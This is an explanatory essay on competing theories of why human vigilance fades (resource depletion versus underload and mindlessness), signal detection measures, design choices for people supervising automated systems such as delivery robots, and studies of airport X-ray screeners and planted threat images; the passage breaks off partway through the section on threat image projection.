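# What competing theories of vigilance imply for human supervision of automation and autonomous agents

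## The supervisor's task and two explanations of fading attention

In psychology, vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something important that seldom happens. Psychologists have studied it since the Second World War because it fades. Someone who watches a display for rare failures misses more of them, or reacts more slowly, as the watch goes on. Automation has made this an everyday problem. Machines do much of the work that people once did by hand, in factories, cockpits, cars and now software, and a person often stays on to catch the machines' mistakes. How well that person protects against them depends in part on why attention fades. Some psychologists hold that watching wears people out, and others that it leaves them with too little to do.

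*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the job that remains for an operator once controllers run a process such as a chemical plant. The operator monitors the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, calls someone more experienced or takes over. To do this, the operator has to be looking at the right reading, notice that it is wrong, work out the cause, decide whether the problem justifies interrupting a process that has run well for months, and then act. The controllers can make a fault harder to notice. If a pipe begins to leak, a controller may compensate by pumping more, which keeps the reading on the panel normal until the pump reaches its limit.

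The better the automation, the less prepared the operator is to take over when it fails. Manual skills decay without use. Operators who run a plant by hand may come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing, but an operator who has to take over from the automation at once has no such picture. The operator also has to notice the failure first. Citing laboratory work on vigilance, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge's conclusion that the task is humanly impossible is too strong for the experiments behind it, in which people went on catching more than half of the signals, though fewer than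 at the start.

### The vigilance decrement

Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for this decline, in which people detect fewer rare events, or respond to them more slowly, as time on a monitoring task increases. Norman Mackworth first measured it in the laboratory. In 1943 the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its well-trained, motivated airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a "clock test", in which a six-inch pointer stepped around a blank white face once a second. Twelve times in 20 minutes (1% of its movements) it skipped a step, and the watcher had to report the skip. According to National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour watch. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* (2022) recounts that watchers recovered fully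 after a half-hour break, so they had not lost their eyesight or skill. A telephone message urging them to try harder also sharply improved their performance. Warning them of a "danger zone" in which to expect more signals had no effect.

Later experimenters found much the same curve with many other tasks. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. With very demanding displays it can begin in the first few minutes. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that the smooth curve describes group averages, and that individual people's records rarely follow it. Half an hour is therefore a poor guide to when a particular supervisor will start missing things.

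### Misses, false alarms and what lies behind them

Suppose a supervisor inspects 1,000 events early in a watch, 20 of which are failures. The supervisor correctly flags 18 of the failures, a detection rate of 90%. The supervisor also flags 49 of the 980 normal events, a false alarm rate of 5%. (A false alarm is a normal event mistaken for a failure.) Late in the watch, the supervisor inspects another 1,000 events, again with 20 failures, and catches 16 of them. The detection rate has dropped to 80%, but we can't tell from that figure alone what has changed.

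Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, separates the possibilities. It treats each event as giving the observer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Failures give more evidence on average than normal events do, but the two overlap, so the observer has to draw a line somewhere and report a failure whenever the evidence passes it. That line is the criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the average failure and the average normal event, or how well the person can tell them apart wherever the line happens to be. Writing H for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the usual formulas are

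d′ = z(H) − z(F) for sensitivity, and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] for the criterion,

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For the early events, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.05) is −1.645, so d′ is 2.93 and c is 0.18. A higher c means a stricter observer.

Here are three ways in which the same supervisor could slip from 18 catches to 16:

| | Failures caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | d′ | c |
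|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the watch | 18 | 49 | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Late, with a stricter criterion | 16 | 18 | 2.93 | 0.62 |
| Late, with lower sensitivity | 16 | 112 | 2.05 | 0.18 |
| Late, ignoring one event in nine | 16 | 44 | 2.54 | 0.43 |

A supervisor with a stricter criterion sees as well as before but has become more reluctant to report problems, perhaps after learning how rare failures are. A supervisor with lower sensitivity has got worse at telling good from bad and raises more false alarms. The supervisor in the last row judges as well as at the start, but only when looking. The formulas still show a drop in sensitivity combined with a stricter criterion, so lapses in attention can be mistaken for changes in judgment. *The vigilance decrement (2025)*, a historical review from Dalhousie University, warns about this confusion.

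Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) note in *Beyond detection rate* that many vigilance tasks produce hardly any false alarms from the start. A false alarm rate already near zero has no room to fall, so a stricter criterion looks the same as a loss of sensitivity. Researchers who count only misses cannot tell the two apart.

### The depletion account

According to the depletion account, monitoring is demanding work that uses up limited attentional resources faster than they recover. Its best-known proponents, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) against an older view that monitoring is undemanding and that people do it badly because it fails to rouse them.

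The supervisor cannot know in advance which event will be the failure and so has to examine all of them. Examining an event means comparing it with something else on the display or with a standard held in memory. In this explanation, each comparison draws on a supply of attention. Most work gives people a chance to recover, but on a watch the next event arrives too soon, so the supply shrinks. Eventually too little is left for the comparison, and failures stop standing out from normal events, which in the table's terms is a fall in sensitivity. *Task Engagement and Attentional Resources* (Matthews, Warm and Smith, 2017) adds that sensitivity falls only if the task needs a good deal of attention to begin with. This fits the results of experiments that blur the digits people have to inspect. The blurring makes the comparison harder, and sensitivity falls markedly within five to ten minutes.

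The strongest support for the account comes from how people feel after the task. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) had 64 students act as quality inspectors for 50 minutes, without telling them how long the session would last. Twenty times a minute, an image of a part appeared for a fifth of a second, drawn as a green dot with a smaller dot on either side. In the 5% of parts that were damaged, one of the small dots was half a centimetre too far out. The students' detection rate fell over the session. Afterwards, half of them filled in the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that rates a task's workload from 0 to 100, and their scores were near the upper end of the scale. Students who had sorted playing cards by suit gave scores near the lower end. The other half of the inspectors filled in a stress questionnaire,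 and were more distressed and less engaged with the task than the general norm.

These scores are strikingly high for a task that consists of looking at dots. But the comparison slightly favors the resource account, because the card sorters worked for only four minutes, and 50 minutes of sorting might also have been hard. More importantly, a high rating shows that people found the watch hard, but doesn't establish that any resource ran low. To support that claim, Warm and colleagues rely partly on ultrasound measurements of blood flow in the brain, which they describe as strong, independent evidence for resource changes. It is still uncertain what the resource is. One proposal is the brain's stored sugar, but Hemmerich and colleagues think this idea needs much more testing before anyone can call it a cause.

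### The underload account

The underload account attributes fading attention to monotony. Ian Robertson and Tom Manly developed its best-known version, the mindlessness theory, out of an interest in absent-minded slips. *Oops!* (Robertson, Manly and colleagues, 1997) opens with a person who pours cream into a coffee that somebody wanted black. This slip happens because a familiar routine carries on while the person's attention is elsewhere, not because the person is exhausted.

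Routines form especially easily during a watch because nearly every event is normal and calls for the same response, or for none. With repetition the response becomes automatic, meaning that an event triggers it without the supervisor assessing the event. Something novel or changing would draw attention back, but a monotonous display provides nothing like that, so the supervisor must keep attention on the task by will alone, and over time attention slips. When a failure finally occurs, the supervisor gives it the usual response, even though they may have been looking at the screen the whole time.

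To detect this, Robertson and colleagues reversed the usual vigilance test. Their participants saw 225 digits in 4.3 minutes and pressed a key for every digit except 3, which appeared 25 times. Participants' key presses sped up just before they wrongly pressed for a 3. The researchers took this as a sign that participants had drifted from controlled to automatic responding and were pressing to the rhythm, in anticipation of the next digit. Participants who made more of these errors also tended to have more slips in daily life, according to both their own reports and their relatives'. *The absent mind* (Manly, Robertson and colleagues, 1999) continued this work with the same task.

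Four minutes of rapid key pressing is quite different from a night shift, and people who hurry will sometimes press by mistake whatever their state of mind. So the speeding-up is good evidence that automatic responding precedes errors, but much weaker evidence that automatic responding increases over an hour of watching.

Reports of task-unrelated thought are better evidence on that point. People report more of these thoughts as a watch goes on, and the rise parallels the fall in detection (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023, *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*). This goes beyond Robertson and Manly's theory, in which attention fades. The reports suggest that attention shifts to other thoughts, so a second group of underload theorists speaks of mind-wandering instead of mindlessness.

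Each theory's best evidence is hard to explain with the other. Thinking about something else takes attention too, so if the supply were running out, stray thoughts should become rarer during a watch, but they become more common. Underload theorists have to explain why a task that supposedly runs on autopilot feels so hard. Grier and colleagues raised this objection. Half of their 64 inspectors used Robertson's reversed rule, pressing a key for every good part and holding back for a damaged one, and they rated the job just as demanding as the other half did. A defender of mindlessness can reply that returning one's attention to a dull task is itself an effort. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since both high and low ratings of effort would then fit it.

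### An established effect without an agreed cause

There is little doubt that detection declines. Researchers have found the decrement with sights, sounds and vibrations on the skin, and the Dalhousie reviewers call it ubiquitous. They include a comparison in which jumping spiders declined much as the human participants did over a watch of roughly 12 minutes, which suggests that the decrement isn't simply due to bored undergraduates.

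Peter Hancock, a long-standing critic of the field, has raised a serious objection. He argues that the decrement is iatrogenic, like an illness caused by treatment, because experimenters impose an artificial watch on people and then measure the damage it does. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that similar declines occur outside the laboratory, in automated driving and military surveillance. They also report a study of mammogram reading in which the ability to spot the critical signs did not fall with time, and they suggest that the high stakes may have helped. So the decrement is common but not inevitable. Hancock's argument would also apply to the operator at the chemical plant, because somebody imposed that watch too.

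Hemmerich and colleagues find that, after nearly eight decades of experiments, the field still has no unified theory of why attention fades. The Dalhousie reviewers do not expect a single explanation to emerge. They see "an element of truth" in each proposal and think several processes operate at once, in proportions that vary with the situation. Some theorists have built hybrid theories on that basis. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) also treat overload and underload as compatible, and explain that the two are hard to distinguish because both produce a decline over time. If the plant's records show that the operator caught nine in ten faults before midnight and eight in ten afterwards, either exhaustion or boredom could explain the drop, but a manager would want to make the job less demanding for an exhausted operator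 and more demanding for a bored one.

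## The instructions each explanation gives a designer

Suppose a company runs 25 delivery robots through the night while one operator watches their cameras. Each robot makes five trips an hour, so the operator oversees 1,000 trips in an eight-hour shift. On one trip in 5,000, or once every five nights on average, a robot strays off the sidewalk into the road while its software reports no problem, and the operator has a few seconds to press a stop button. A year of 250 shifts would bring about 50 such failures, far too few to show whether the operator's catch rate drops from nine in ten early in the night to eight in ten later. The job's designer can't wait for the company's records to show what works, and so has to start from some view of why attention fades.

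A designer who accepts the depletion account will try to make each trip easier to check and leave time for recovery. One who accepts the underload account will try to keep the job from becoming routine. These aims sometimes lead to the same decision.

### Breaks and clearer signals

Both accounts imply that watches should be short. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites a review of military, medical, nuclear and other work in which performance got worse within 5 to 15 minutes. It also notes that the field has no agreed standard, based on this research, for how long a person may monitor without a break.

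The accounts differ over what the operator should do during the break. If attention runs down, the operator needs rest, but if monotony is the problem, a different task should be enough. *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) compared the two. In its first experiment, 266 students watched small ovals flash beside the center of a screen and pressed a key when one appeared slightly farther out than usual. After just under two minutes, one group rested for about as long, another switched to watching for a rare letter, and a third carried on. When they returned to the ovals, the rested students told the two positions apart slightly better than before, while both other groups got worse. Responses slowed by 18 milliseconds after rest, 33 after the letter task and 70 without any break. A second experiment, with 521 students, included short memory tasks among the interruptions, and rest again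 gave the best results.

This favors rest, but watching for letters is monotonous too, so an underload theorist wouldn't have expected it to help much. A few minutes at a screen is also very different from a night shift. More practically, Helton and Russell say that people need to know when a break will end. Otherwise, waiting for the signal to resume work becomes another vigilance task.

Clearer failure signals also suit both accounts. They make each comparison less demanding, and a conspicuous failure can draw back attention that has wandered. *Signal salience and the mindlessness theory of vigilance* (Helton and Warm, 2008) tested 176 people with either clear or faint signals. Signal clarity affected both their overall performance and how fast it declined. Off-task thoughts were related to overall performance but not to the decline, which is hard to reconcile with the view that daydreaming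 causes the decline.

The company could mark the edge of the sidewalk in a bright color on the robots' video. It should be more careful about making the whole job easier. Esterman and Rothlein (2019), in *Models of sustained attention*, note that easier tasks sometimes produce larger decrements, which is hard to explain if effort alone wears people out.

### More to do, or less

The accounts disagree about how much to give the operator to do. If every inspection uses up attention, the operator should have fewer robots, and trips should come more slowly. Matthews and colleagues report that sensitivity is most likely to fall when events come fast and the watcher has to compare each with a remembered standard. A depletion theorist would therefore also put a picture of a normal crossing beside the live one, so that the operator doesn't have to remember what a normal crossing looks like.

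If the underload account is right, the operator needs events that call for different responses, and 50 robots doing the same thing may be no better than 25. Adding robots could relieve the low demand, rare targets and infrequent engagement that *Underload on the Road* lists among the conditions that make a decrement likely, but a faster stream of nearly identical trips also gives the operator more chances to fall into a routine. Robertson and Manly's participants slipped into automatic responding even with digits arriving at nearly one a second.

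The accounts differ more sharply on extra tasks. Helton and Russell describe their earlier experiments, in which people's performance declined faster when they had to remember something while they watched. They also cite an experiment by Caggiano and Parasuraman in which people watching for changes in position got worse over time when they also had to remember positions, but not when they had to remember words. So a depletion theorist would prefer no extra tasks, but if the operator must have one, would choose a verbal task such as phone calls over a spatial one such as route planning.

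*Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, 2013) passes on a recommendation to give underloaded drivers secondary tasks that make driving more novel and demanding. It mentions a trivia game that reduced drivers' fatigue. But a less tired driver may still miss a hazard while thinking about a trivia question.

The operator could also occasionally drive a robot by remote control. According to Saxby and colleagues, this might help because a task that keeps requiring action reminds people what they are trying to do, whereas someone who only monitors has to keep the goal in mind unaided. Regular driving would also preserve the manual skills that Bainbridge worried would decay. A depletion theorist would reply that driving takes attention too, and that the other robots still need watching.

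Planted failures, which the company inserts into the video, interrupt the routine because the usual response is now sometimes wrong. They don't restore a depleted supply of attention, though a depletion theorist might still want them for measuring detection. They may also make operators readier to press the button. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* attributes the rise in missed targets to a stricter criterion for reporting a target, lapses of attention and a change in how inattentive people guess. If operators adopt a stricter criterion because failures almost never happen, making failures seem more common should relax it, whether or not their attention improves.

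| Design choice | If watching depletes attention | If monotony lets attention slip |
|---|---|---|
| Length of watch | Short, with real rest, so that attention recovers | Short, with rest or a different job, to interrupt the routine |
| Systems per person | Few, because each adds inspections | Enough to keep the person occupied, if they call for different decisions |
| Event rate | Slow, to allow recovery between events | Moderate and varied: fast repetition builds a routine, and long gaps invite daydreams |
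| Clarity of the failure signal | High, so that each comparison takes little attention | High, so that a failure attracts attention by itself |
| Added tasks | None, or tasks that use other abilities, such as speech | Some, preferably connected with the systems |
| Periodic manual control | Little during a watch, because it competes with monitoring | Regular, because acting keeps the goal in mind |
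| Planted failures | Useful for measurement, but they restore nothing | Frequent enough that the usual response is sometimes wrong |

### The robot watch, designed twice

A company that follows the instructions in the depletion column splits the fleet between two screens, so that each shows about one trip a minute. Three operators rotate through the screens. Each watches for 20 minutes, then rests for ten in another room, where a clock shows when to return. The screens show the sidewalk edge and a reference picture. Other staff answer the phone, and nobody on watch drives a robot.

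An underload theorist would say that the company made the job worse by hiring two more operators. Each operator now watches a third of the trips, or about 333 a night, all nearly identical. Each can expect a real failure during their watch only once in 15 nights, or three working weeks. The rest periods help, but the work between them has become more monotonous.

If the company follows the underload column, it keeps one operator supervising all 25 robots. Three times an hour, the operator takes over a robot and drives it for two minutes. The operator also explains delays to customers. The company plants four failures a night, so that about one trip in 240 appears to go wrong instead of one in 5,000. The operator gets the same clear display and the same breaks, during which a colleague covers the screen.

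A depletion theorist would object that the operator still has the original 1,000 trips to check and now has to drive and talk as well. Under either theory, remote driving takes six minutes of every hour, during which nobody is watching the other 24 robots. If failures last only a few seconds, even an operator who never lost concentration would miss nearly one in ten of them. The company gains only if the extra involvement improves detection during the rest of the hour by more than that loss.

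### Tired from doing nothing

Desmond and Hancock (2001), in *Active and Passive Fatigue States*, distinguished two kinds of fatigue. Active fatigue comes from making continual adjustments for a long time, as a driver does on a busy road. Passive fatigue builds up over hours of monitoring a system that seldom or never requires a response. It offers an alternative explanation for why people often come away from a monotonous job tired, a fact that seems to favor the depletion account. Desmond and Hancock expected automation to replace drivers' active fatigue with the passive kind.

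Saxby and colleagues produced both in a driving simulator. Some of their 108 students fought gusts of wind, some monitored a fully automated car, and some drove normally. Those in the automated car reported the lowest workload and lost the most task engagement (energy, interest and concentration). In a second study, 168 students finished with a few minutes of ordinary driving, during which a parked van pulled out in front of them. Those who had been monitoring took an average of 1.38 seconds to brake, compared with 1.16 seconds for those who had fought the wind. Most of the students hit the van, including all 28 who had monitored for half an hour. The second study measured how quickly people react soon after taking back the wheel, so it is only indirect evidence about noticing a rare failure during a watch.

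The low workload ratings are harder to explain by depletion. Grier and colleagues' inspectors, who judged 20 parts a minute, found their watch very demanding, but the students in the automated car found theirs easy. One explanation may not cover both jobs. The robot operator, with two trips a minute, falls between them.

In *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, Chong and Baldwin (2021) go further and treat the two accounts as describing different kinds of fatigue. Underload produces passive fatigue, and overload produces active fatigue. A designer would then have to find out which kind the operator has. Saxby and colleagues think reducing workload may help only with active fatigue.

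Matthews and colleagues propose that task engagement, which people report on a questionnaire, can serve as a marker of how much attentional resource they have. If that is right, a boring job that lowers engagement also lowers the supply of attention, so underload is one cause of depletion. They support this with a study of 204 people, 96 of whom had a cold on the second day of testing. The colds reduced both engagement and detection, and the loss of engagement accounted statistically for the whole effect on detection. Their other study fits less well, because engagement predicted detection when people compared two lines on the screen but not when they compared lines with a remembered pair. A marker of general attention should have predicted both.

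This proposal could make the depletion account very hard to refute. A depletion theorist can say that remote driving increased the supply by raising engagement if detection improves, or that it used up the supply if detection gets worse.

Saxby and colleagues suggest a test that could distinguish a shortage of attention from a failure to apply it. The company would compare a fresh operator with one late in a watch, first on easy work and then on harder work. The gap in their performance should widen on the harder work if the late operator is short of attention, but narrow if that operator has been holding back effort, because harder work should prompt more effort. Earlier driving studies mostly found the second pattern, with fatigue doing more harm on easy roads. Saxby and colleagues didn't vary the difficulty of their own final drive, and they accept that a shortage of attention could still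 explain their results.

### What "load" can mean

For that test, the company has to decide how to make the work harder. It could give the operator more trips to inspect, make failures harder to recognize, or give the operator more control over the robots. All three could raise a workload score, but they may affect attention differently.

More items to check can keep people busy without keeping them attentive. In *Subjective Perceptions of Occupational Fatigue in Community Pharmacists*, one pharmacist preferred steadily busy days because it was hard to re-engage after a lull. Others described working on autopilot even when the pharmacy wasn't slow, and noticed only when they couldn't remember a prescription they had just checked. These accounts are recollections rather than error counts, but they suggest that a full queue does little to prevent people from checking on autopilot.

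Performance declines faster when digits are blurred and harder to tell apart, but the effect of memory is less certain. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, had 57 students spend 40 minutes checking pairs of letters. Some could judge each pair from what was on the screen, and others had to compare it with a remembered rule. The remembered rule produced a steeper decline only when the researchers applied a deadline for responding. They attribute this to microlapses, interruptions of thought that last tens of milliseconds and become more frequent as a watch goes on. One lapse makes another more likely before the check is finished, so the later steps slow down most. The robot company might therefore gain more from giving the operator extra time, for example by having each robot pause at the curb, than from simplifying the judgment.

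The students who drove in gusting wind had to work the controls more than those who drove normally. They reported more workload and, in the first study, more engagement. But the gusts also made them feel stressed and less in control, so keeping people busy with the controls doesn't necessarily give them a say over what happens. Saxby and colleagues say that people stay more engaged when they have some freedom to manage a task's demands.

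Much of the conflict between the two columns disappears once these meanings of "load" are separated. The evidence for reducing load comes mainly from experiments with more items or harder judgments, while the evidence for adding it comes mainly from giving people something to control. The company could let the operator choose routes and decide when robots set off, and reduce the number of crossings the operator has to check. Both theorists could accept this design unless the operator had to look at a route map and a crossing at the same time.

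### Advice from other theories

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015), in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, combine parts of both accounts. In their theory, the supply of attention stays the same throughout a watch, but the mind tends to wander by default. Executive control, the ability to keep a goal in mind and direct attention toward it, restrains this tendency but weakens with time, so more attention goes to daydreams. According to Guidetti and colleagues, the theory also claims that wandering does no harm when a task leaves attention to spare. A designer following this theory would make failures obvious enough for a half-attentive operator to notice, and would remind the operator of the goal at intervals, perhaps by asking which robot is nearest a busy road. Unrelated extra tasks seem unwise, since they take attention just as daydreams do. The evidence is mixed. Luna,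 Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, mention two earlier studies that went against the theory. In their own analysis of records from 617 people, control and vigilance declined together, but the correlations between the two declines were small.

Robert Kurzban and colleagues' opportunity-cost theory treats waning attention as a choice about what is worth doing. As *Feeling the force* summarizes it, the feeling of effort signals what a person gives up by staying on the task, and daydreaming is an attractive alternative that is always available. If the reward for watching is fixed, watching becomes less worthwhile over time, and people put in less effort. On this theory, a designer should make watching more rewarding. Esterman and Rothlein describe an experiment in which the prospect of a reward eliminated the decrement,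 and Chong and Baldwin cite a driving game that delayed fatigue by rewarding good driving. A bonus for detecting real failures would hardly motivate the robot operator, who would have a chance to earn it once in five nights, so the company would also have to reward detecting planted failures. *When do we experience effort?* rejects the idea that felt effort signals cost, but rewards could work even if that part of the theory is wrong. Sharpe and colleagues are more doubtful about the practical benefit because they judge the effect of motivation to be real but modest.

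*In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) argues that people who pay less attention to an imposed watch are adapting sensibly to bad conditions, and that whoever designed the work is responsible. Hancock advises designing systems so that nobody has to watch in this way, rather than starting from the table. Sharpe and colleagues reach a similar position from the premise that biology may set a nearly fixed limit on attention, although they say the evidence doesn't yet prove this. They call passive monitoring of automation perhaps the worst possible fit for human attention, and favor rotating staff, automation that adjusts to the operator's state, and handovers that help people re-engage before taking control. For the robots, Hancock's advice might mean adding a second, independent sensor that stops a robot whenever its reading of where the sidewalk ends differs from the first sensor's. If that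 sensor caught nine failures in ten, the rest would come about once in 50 nights, and anyone the company still employed to catch them would have a duller watch than before.

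## Airport X-ray screening: short watches and planted threats

The robot company would need years to find out whether its operator misses more failures late at night, but airports can answer a similar question about their screeners in months. At a security checkpoint, a screener looks at X-ray images of cabin bags and clears each bag or sends it for a hand search. Real guns and bombs are extremely rare, but software adds fictional ones to some images and records whether the screener catches them. Airports also limit how long a screener may look at images, so researchers can extend the watch and see whether detection falls.

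### The 20-minute rule

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) normally limits people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least ten minutes without reviewing images. The limit applies only when images arrive without a gap. Screeners don't have to rest during the ten minutes, and most rotate to another post, where they help passengers unpack or search bags by hand. An underload theorist would accept this rotation, but a depletion theorist would prefer that screeners rest.

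The limit on screening time has little direct evidence behind it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, write that it did not come from research on X-ray images. After consulting an airport security expert, they believe that regulators took it from vigilance experiments of the kind Mackworth began. In the United States, officers screen for 30 minutes at a time, with about an hour between sessions. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, found it unclear where the 30-minute limit came from.

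Many airports are moving image review to quiet rooms away from the checkpoint. Screeners who rotate every 20 minutes lose time walking back and forth, so airports have a practical reason to ask whether they could work longer sessions.

### An hour at the screen

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, had 71 professional screeners from a European airport examine simulated baggage images for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Each screener did the test twice, a few weeks apart. One bag in eight contained a gun, a knife or a bomb in one session, and half the bags did in the other.

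Detection did not fall over the hour in either group. Sensitivity even rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because the screeners were warming up. Screeners who went without breaks reported more distress but detected threats just as well. This matters for the depletion account, whose supporters rely heavily on how stressful people find a watch.

The screeners' criterion for reporting a threat did change. When one bag in eight contained a threat, they became less willing to report threats after the first 20 minutes and raised fewer false alarms. When half of the bags contained one, they became more willing to report threats and raised more false alarms. The screeners had been told how common threats would be, but they seem to have adjusted only after experiencing it.

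To separate criterion from sensitivity, the researchers needed a suitable formula. The ordinary d′ is valid only if the evidence from threats varies as much from bag to bag as the evidence from harmless contents. With X-ray images it seems to vary more, so they used

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)],

where s is the spread of the evidence from harmless bags divided by the spread from bags with threats. If s is 1, dₐ equals d′. Buser and colleagues estimated s at 0.65. The choice of formula can change the diagnosis. Take the supervisor who slipped from 18 catches to 16 while false alarms fell from 49 to 18. By the ordinary formula, sensitivity stayed at 2.93 and only the criterion moved. With s at 0.65, sensitivity drops from 2.79 to 2.61, so the same record now shows a supervisor who has also got a little worse at telling failures from normal events.

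An hour-long laboratory test is still less demanding than screening at a checkpoint. Missing a simulated bomb harms no one, and even one threat in eight bags is a far higher rate than at any real checkpoint.

### Longer watches at working airports

Meuter and Lacherez (2016) examined four months of records from an Australian airport, where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. Detection of fictional threats held steady when screeners examined fewer than about 5.4 images a minute, but declined when they examined more. According to Buser and colleagues, this decline was from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, which would mean that misses more than doubled, from 6% to 13%. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes the same decline as only two percentage points, so its size is uncertain.

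Over four months in the 2023 field study, 22 screeners at an international airport could work for up to an hour at a time, while 19 colleagues kept to about 20 minutes. Both groups worked in a room near the checkpoint and together examined 436,512 images. The screeners with the longer limit stopped after 35 minutes on average. They caught 85.5% of the fictional threats, compared with 85.7% for their colleagues.

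Within the long sessions, time alone had no statistically significant effect on detection, but it did when the workload was high. The study's estimates imply roughly the following detection rates for a typical screener around midday. "Early" and "late" are one standard deviation before and after the average moment in a session, and the workload levels are defined the same way.

| Images per minute | Early in the session | Late in the session |
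|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| High | 87% | 81% |

A fall from 87% to 81% is serious for the bags affected, but only 15% of the images appeared under such a high workload. Differences between screeners accounted for 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time in the session, workload, time of day and date combined. Buser and colleagues suggest that airports might gain more by attending to these differences than by controlling the workload, and that watches of 30 to 40 minutes would be feasible if other airports get similar results.

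The study's design probably makes long watches look better than they are, because screeners could stop whenever they felt tired. The later minutes therefore come disproportionately from people who still felt able to go on. Survey respondents said that the work became difficult after 39 minutes on average, and that about 32 minutes would be ideal. Performance might decline more steeply if an airport made everyone continue for 40 minutes.

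The workload figure is also hard to interpret because it counts the images a screener got through per minute, which can rise because the queue is long or because the screener has started to rush. In the second case, rushing may explain the misses as well as the high workload figure.

*Time on Task Effects during Interactive Visual Search*, by Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues, reports two online experiments in which the researchers set the length of the watch. Airports are replacing flat X-ray images with three-dimensional scans that screeners can rotate and enlarge, and the researchers expected the extra handling to worsen any decline in performance over time. Members of the public searched simulated bags for either 20 or 30 minutes. Some could rotate the bags, and others saw two fixed views. One bag in five contained a target. The analysis covered 695 people.

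People who could rotate the bags were slower but more accurate. With both kinds of display, people answered faster as time went on and more often called a bag safe, so they missed more threats and raised fewer false alarms. The change was gradual, and overall accuracy was no worse with the 30-minute limit than with the 20-minute one. But Godwin and colleagues had excluded 136 people who got fewer than half of the threat bags or fewer than half of the safe bags right. This is a sensible way to remove careless participants from an online experiment, but it may also have removed some of the people whose attention failed most.

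### Faster answers, fewer alarms

A depletion theorist would expect detection to fall most when images come fast, and both airport studies found this. In the 2023 study, screeners with the longer limit examined about seven images a minute on average and spent 3.6 seconds on each, so they were looking at bags less than half the time. If attention recovers in the gaps between bags, a normal flow may leave enough time for recovery, but a heavy one may not.

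The screeners in the field study became faster and sent fewer bags to be searched by hand. Buser and colleagues conclude that the depletion account can't explain this, because a screener who is running out of attention should become slower and have more trouble telling a hairdryer from a gun.

They think the underload account fits the results less well, since boredom should do the most harm when few images arrive, yet detection held up well then. This counts against the idea that screeners daydream because they have too little to do. It is weaker evidence against the mindlessness theory, because a screener who clears bag after bag at an increasing pace could be responding automatically, like the participants in Robertson and Manly's digit task.

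Buser and colleagues prefer Rubinstein's dynamic-allocation resource theory (2020), in which screeners change how they work to save attention rather than running out of it. They search faster and report fewer threats, which lowers detection, false alarms and response times together. In an earlier experiment by Ghylin and colleagues (2007), which fits this theory, screeners who worked for four hours showed all three declines, with no significant change in sensitivity.

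Saving effort can't easily explain, though, why screeners in the laboratory became readier to report threats when half of the bags contained them. The idea that people learn how common threats are explains this directly. Such learning would also push people toward answering "safe" in Godwin and colleagues' experiments, where four bags in five were harmless. It is a less convincing explanation for the field study, because professional screeners already know that nearly every bag is harmless. Some of their extra speed may therefore have come from a wish to save effort, or from routine.

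### Missing what is rarely there

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with targets dropped from 50% to 1%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people searching for rare targets look at fewer of the objects in each image, decide sooner that nothing is there, and become less willing to report a target.

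Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2013) had newly trained airport officers search five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. These threats were rare in the first three sets, common in the fourth and rare again in the fifth. The officers did better when threats were common, and the improvement lasted into the final set, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests that a period with many threats can prepare a screener for a period with few.

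The prevalence effect gets worse as targets get rarer. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game, and found very poor detection of items that hardly ever appeared. The detection rate followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by roughly the same amount.

Shorter watches are unlikely to reduce the prevalence effect much, because it doesn't depend on a long session and a rested screener comes back to the same stream of harmless bags. To reduce it, an airport has to make threats seem more common.

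### Planting threats

Airports plant fictional threats using software called threat image projection, and air traffic controllers have tried something similar with fictional aircraft. The software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of images. The screener then learns that the threat was fictional, and the software records whether the screener detected it. In the long sessions of the 2023 field study, a planted threat appeared about once every six or seven minutes.

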